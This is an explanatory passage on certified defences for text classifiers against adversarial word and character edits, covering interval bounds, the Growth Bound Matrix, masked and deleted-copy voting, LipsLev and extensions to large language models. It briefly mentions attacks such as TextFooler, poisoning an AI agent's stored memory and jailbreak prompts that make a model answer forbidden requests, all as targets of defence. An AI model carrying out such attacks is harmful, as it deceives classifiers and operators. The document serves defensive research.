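Even when adversarial training gives good results, the attack used in training or testing may have missed the worst version of a text. Interval bound propagation avoids searching for that version by calculating limits on the classifier's output that hold for every allowed version at once. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) describes how Jia and colleagues applied it to synonym substitutions in 2019.

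For each word, the method takes the embeddings of the word and its listed synonyms and finds the lowest and highest value at each position. These ranges form a box that contains all of those embeddings. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, *a* and *b*, and one unit of the network computes 2*a* − 3*b* + 0.5. The values below are invented.

| Word | *a* | *b* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| charming | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
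| quaint | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| pleasant | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Box | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.3 to 1.8 |

The lower limit combines the lowest *a* with the highest *b*, because *b* has a negative weight, and the upper limit does the reverse. In general, for a layer with weights *W* and constants *c*,

lower = *W*⁺*l* + *W*⁻*u* + *c*

upper = *W*⁺*u* + *W*⁻*l* + *c*

where *l* and *u* are the limits on the layer's input, and *W*⁺ and *W*⁻ are the positive and negative weights. The output limits become the input limits of the next layer. If the true label's lowest possible logit is still above the highest possible logit of every other label at the end, no combination of listed synonyms can change the prediction. For a text of 20 words with 10 synonyms each, one such calculation covers all 7 × 10²⁰ versions.

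The limits are safe but loose. No word in the example gives an output above 1.4, but the box allows 1.8 because it includes a point with the *a* of "charming" and the *b* of "pleasant". This slack can grow from layer to layer, so an ordinary classifier rarely gets a useful certificate. Developers have to train the network to keep its limits narrow, which explains why, in the comparison above, the convolutional network lost 8 points on unaltered reviews and the recurrent one lost 11.5. On questions sorted into ten topics, the recurrent network fell from 74.7% to 54.3%.

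The method also needs short lists of substitutes, because if any character could replace any other at every position, the box would contain every text of the same length. The box has a fixed number of positions, so it can't represent an inserted or deleted word.

### The Growth Bound Matrix

Bouri and Saoud limit how sensitive the network is instead of tracking boxes through it. Each entry *M*ᵢⱼ of their Growth Bound Matrix is at least as large as the steepest slope of output *i* with respect to input *j*, anywhere in the allowed range. If the inputs change by δ, it follows that

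|*F*ᵢ(*x* + δ) − *F*ᵢ(*x*)| ≤ *M*ᵢ₁|δ₁| + *M*ᵢ₂|δ₂| + …

The unit in the example has entries 2 and 3. Replacing "charming" with "pleasant" lowers both *a* and *b* by 0.2, so the output can change by at most 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0. It changes by only 0.2 because the two effects partly cancel.

Training adds the sum of all entries to the loss:

loss = (1 − β) × ordinary loss + β × sum of *M*ᵢⱼ

where β sets the balance between accuracy and stability. In a recurrent network, this cut the sum from 96.5 to 45.3. Bouri and Saoud derive formulas for *M* for convolutional networks, recurrent networks and a newer design called S4. A pass through the training data took the recurrent network 25 seconds, compared with almost five minutes for interval bounds.

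The paper describes the result as "84.3% certified robust accuracy", 16.7 points better than interval bounds. However, 84.3% is the recurrent network's accuracy under the PSO attack, not the share of reviews for which the inequality proves that the label is safe. PWWS reduced the same network's accuracy to 76.8%. Certified accuracy can never be higher than accuracy under the worst attack that stays within the limits, so 84.3% measures only how the network did against PSO.

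It still worked well as a training method and lost no accuracy on unaltered reviews. A version for BERT kept 90.6% accuracy under the TextFooler attack, compared with 10.3% without a defence. But the formulas cover only the layers placed after BERT, so they don't limit how much a changed word can shift BERT's own output.

### Voting over masked copies

Another way to get a proof is to classify many randomly altered copies of a text and return the most common label. SAFER (Ye et al., 2020) makes the copies by replacing words with random synonyms from a fixed list. RanMASK (Zeng et al.) replaces random words with a mask symbol, so the operator doesn't need to know which synonyms an attacker might use. The classifier trains on masked texts so that it can handle missing words.

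The proof for masking is a counting argument. A 20-word text has 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 masked copies that each show 2 words and hide the other 18. If an attacker changes 2 words, 18 stay the same, so 18 × 17 / 2 = 153 of the copies show only unchanged words. Those copies are identical for the original and the altered text, so the classifier must give each one the same label in both cases. The attacker can influence only the other 37 copies, or 19.5%.

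In a task with two labels, let the leading label have a share *p* of the votes. At worst, the attacker moves 19.5% of the votes from it to the other label. It stays ahead if

*p* − 0.195 > (1 − *p*) + 0.195

which means *p* must be above 69.5%. The same count gives the limits for other numbers of changes.

| Words changed | Copies the attacker can influence | Votes the leading label needs |
|---|---|---|
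| 1 | 10.0% | over 60.0% |
| 2 | 19.5% | over 69.5% |
| 3 | 28.4% | over 78.4% |
| 4 | 36.8% | over 86.8% |
| 5 | 44.7% | over 94.7% |
| 6 | 52.1% | impossible |

The guarantee depends on hiding nearly all the words in each copy. If each copy showed 10 of the 20 words, two changes would affect 76% of the copies, and even a unanimous vote would not guarantee the result. But a classifier that sees only two words of a short review often can't tell what the reviewer thought. This is less of a problem for long texts. A 200-word review with 90% of its words hidden still shows 20 of them, and two changes again affect only about 19% of the copies.

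A long text has far too many possible copies to try them all, so the operator draws a random sample, and the certificate holds only with a stated probability. Huang, Marchant and colleagues used 1,000 copies to choose the label and 4,000 more to estimate the vote shares, with 95% confidence.

### Inserted and deleted words

A single inserted word invalidates RanMASK's guarantee, because the count is valid only if both texts have the same number of words. BAE can insert words. Text-CRS (2024) offers separate certificates for synonym swaps, insertions, deletions and reordering. Huang, Marchant and colleagues report that these certificates give no guarantee against general word edits for texts longer than two words.

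Their own system, CERT-ED, deletes words from the copies instead of masking them. The original and the altered text can then shrink to the same copy even if their lengths differ. If the system deletes each word with probability *p*, the label is safe against any *r* insertions, deletions or substitutions, where

*r* = log*ₚ*(½(2 + μ′ − μ)), rounded down

Here μ is a low estimate of the leading label's share of the votes, and μ′ is a high estimate of the runner-up's. Even if the vote is unanimous, *r* can't exceed log*ₚ*(½), which limits it to 3 edits when the system deletes 80% of words, 6 at 90% and 13 at 95%.

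The table compares an undefended RoBERTa classifier with the two voting systems built on it. The last two columns show the number of edits the certificate covers for the median text. For RanMASK, those edits are only substitutions.

| Texts (average length) | Words removed | Undefended accuracy | RanMASK accuracy | CERT-ED accuracy | RanMASK edits | CERT-ED edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News by topic (38 words) | 80% | 94.8% | 93.9% | 93.3% | 2 | 2 |
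| Long film reviews (231) | 90% | 93.5% | 86.9% | 88.3% | 2 | 2 |
| Spam and normal email (228) | 90% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| Unreliable news, LUN (270) | 90% | 99.2% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
| Unreliable news, SatNews (385) | 95% | 94.2% | 90.1% | 92.1% | 7 | 8 |

Signs of spam appear throughout an email, so a tenth of the words is usually enough to recognise it. For the median email, CERT-ED's guarantee covers six edits, the maximum, and accuracy hardly changes. A film review may depend on one "not", and CERT-ED loses 5.2 points of accuracy on reviews. In the worked case, that means about 5,200 additional wrong labels among the 99,000 honest reviews, to protect against 1,000 altered ones. The same calculation for email gives about 200 additional wrong labels.

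Attackers also make far more than two edits, with TextFooler changing about 13 words in a typical long film review. Voting may still help when an attack exceeds the certified number of edits, but the results vary widely. In Bouri and Saoud's test on film reviews, accuracy under TextFooler was 9.5% with SAFER, 22.0% with RanMASK and 84.4% with Text-CRS, compared with 10.3% for undefended BERT. RanMASK was 93.2% accurate on unaltered reviews in that test, so it probably hid far fewer words there.

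With a fixed deletion rate, a system keeps more words of a long text than it needs, which lowers the number of edits it can certify. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the rate with the length of the text. For example, a system that keeps about 23 words of an average review by deleting 90% can keep the same number from a 1,000-word review by deleting 97.7%. This increased the average number of certified edits by more than 50% across four kinds of text, with the largest gains on the longest texts. Accuracy on unaltered texts fell by at most two percentage points compared with the older systems.

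### Certificates for single characters

For character edits, Abad Rocamora and colleagues developed LipsLev, which doesn't need voting. It calculates a number *G*, called a Lipschitz constant, that limits how much one inserted, deleted or replaced character can change the gap between two logits. The certified number of edits is then

*r* = (gap between the two highest logits) / *G*, rounded down

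assuming the same *G* for every pair of labels. If *G* is 1 and the gap is 2.4, no two character edits can change the label. The system finds *G* by multiplying limits for the individual layers. This requires a distance between lists of vectors that still works when an insertion makes one list longer, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues took one from research on time series.

With ordinary training, the gap is much too small compared with *G*. One version of the network classified 87% of one-line reviews correctly, but its *G* was about 129 and it got no certificates. LipsLev therefore divides each layer's output by that layer's limit during training, which keeps *G* at 1 or below. Accuracy in the same test fell to 67%.

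The table gives the share of texts that the network labels correctly and whose labels LipsLev proves safe. For one edit, Abad Rocamora and colleagues also found the true share by trying every possible change, up to about 86,000 per news story.

| Texts | Accuracy, unaltered | Proved, 1 edit | True share, 1 edit | Proved, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News by topic | 74.8% | 38.8% | 62.1% | 13.9% |
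| One-line film reviews | 69.7% | 18.7% | 45.2% | 1.8% |
| Long film reviews | 74.6% | 31.4% | 67.4% | 5.9% |
| Fake and real news (50 articles) | 98.0% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 75.3% |

LipsLev takes about a hundredth of a second per news story, while trying every edit takes 29 seconds. But it works only on small convolutional networks that process text one character at a time. Transformers such as BERT have no finite Lipschitz constant in their usual form, and their tokenizers can turn one changed letter into several changed tokens. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on such methods, calls LipsLev a first step in applying them to language.

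An operator who worries about misspellings may do better with CERT-ED. It counts edits by word, so misspelling a word is one substitution, however many letters change. On news stories, its median certificate is two edits, which covers any misspelling of any two words, and its accuracy on normal text is 93.3%. An inserted space counts as two edits because it turns one word into two.

### Certificates for large language models

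Voting needs only the label a classifier returns, so it also works with a large language model that returns one. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) lists prompt masking among the methods that apply to models of any design. The obstacle is the number of copies, since an operator who pays per request would pay for 5,000 requests to certify one review.

Other recent work extends the proofs to different problems. *SMSR* (2026) uses the counting argument to protect an AI agent's memory. The attacker controls a limited number of the stored entries that the agent might retrieve, and these entries take the place of the changed words in the argument. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) deals with prompts that make a model answer forbidden requests. It notes that the standard proof for images relies on adding continuous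 random noise to each pixel, which has no direct equivalent for words from a fixed vocabulary.

*WARP* (2026) repairs a transformer classifier by adjusting the weights of an inner layer until chosen texts get the right label with a minimum margin γ. The label then stays correct as long as the network's internal representation of the text moves by less than γ/(2*L*), where *L* is the Lipschitz constant of the layers that follow. This limit can't be converted into a number of words or letters that can safely change, because changing one letter can move the representation by any amount.

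### Edits outside the certificate

Paraphrases usually exceed all of these budgets. The attack that reworded the "appealingly juvenile trifle" review made ten word edits in a twelve-word text, while the masking count stops at five even for a text of 20 words.

Certificates that rely on synonym lists have a different gap, because they cover only swaps to listed words. Interval bounds and SAFER allow a large or unlimited number of these swaps, but if the list for "plot" contains "story" and the attacker writes "storyline", the proof no longer applies. Bouri and Saoud consider it unrealistic to assume the defender knows the attacker's list.

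RanMASK and CERT-ED have the opposite problem. They allow any word to replace another, including "bad" for "good", so they can certify that the label will stay the same after edits that should change it. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues acknowledge that the number of edits is only a proxy for whether the text keeps its meaning.

A certificate also doesn't show that the label is right. If a spammer writes a new message that the classifier mistakes for normal email, the wrong label may still be certified. Certified accuracy counts only correctly labelled texts, but an operator looking at one incoming message can't tell whether its label is right.

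Within its limits, however, a certificate is stronger evidence of robustness than the same number in a detection benchmark, because it holds even against attackers who know everything about the system, apart from a small chance of error in the voting. By Tramèr's equivalence, it also implies a detector with its own guarantee, which nobody has shown for the detectors with 98% detection rates.

### Running costs

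Adversarial training and the Growth Bound Matrix require more compute during training but none when the classifier labels a text beyond what it already uses. Interval bounds and LipsLev add a short calculation if the operator wants a certificate for each text. All four methods use less compute when labelling texts than any detector that needs extra runs of the classifier.

Voting takes far longer than RTD-Guard. Judging by Zhu and colleagues' timings, BERT labels a news story in about 3.6 milliseconds, and adding RTD-Guard brings the total to 14. Voting would take 3.6 seconds per story with 1,000 copies, or 18 seconds with the full 5,000 used for certificates. Labelling 100,000 stories on one machine would therefore take 24 minutes with RTD-Guard, four days by voting without certificates and three weeks with them. CERT-ED reduces the time because its copies are shorter, and Huang, Marchant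 and colleagues found it about three times as fast as RanMASK.

Unlike repair, voting does this work for every text, so an attacker can't slow the service down by triggering a detector. But the attacker doesn't need a detector to do that, because every ordinary message already takes as much computation as thousands of messages would without voting. A mail provider could reduce the load by voting only on messages that contain links or attachments, where a wrong label does the most harm.
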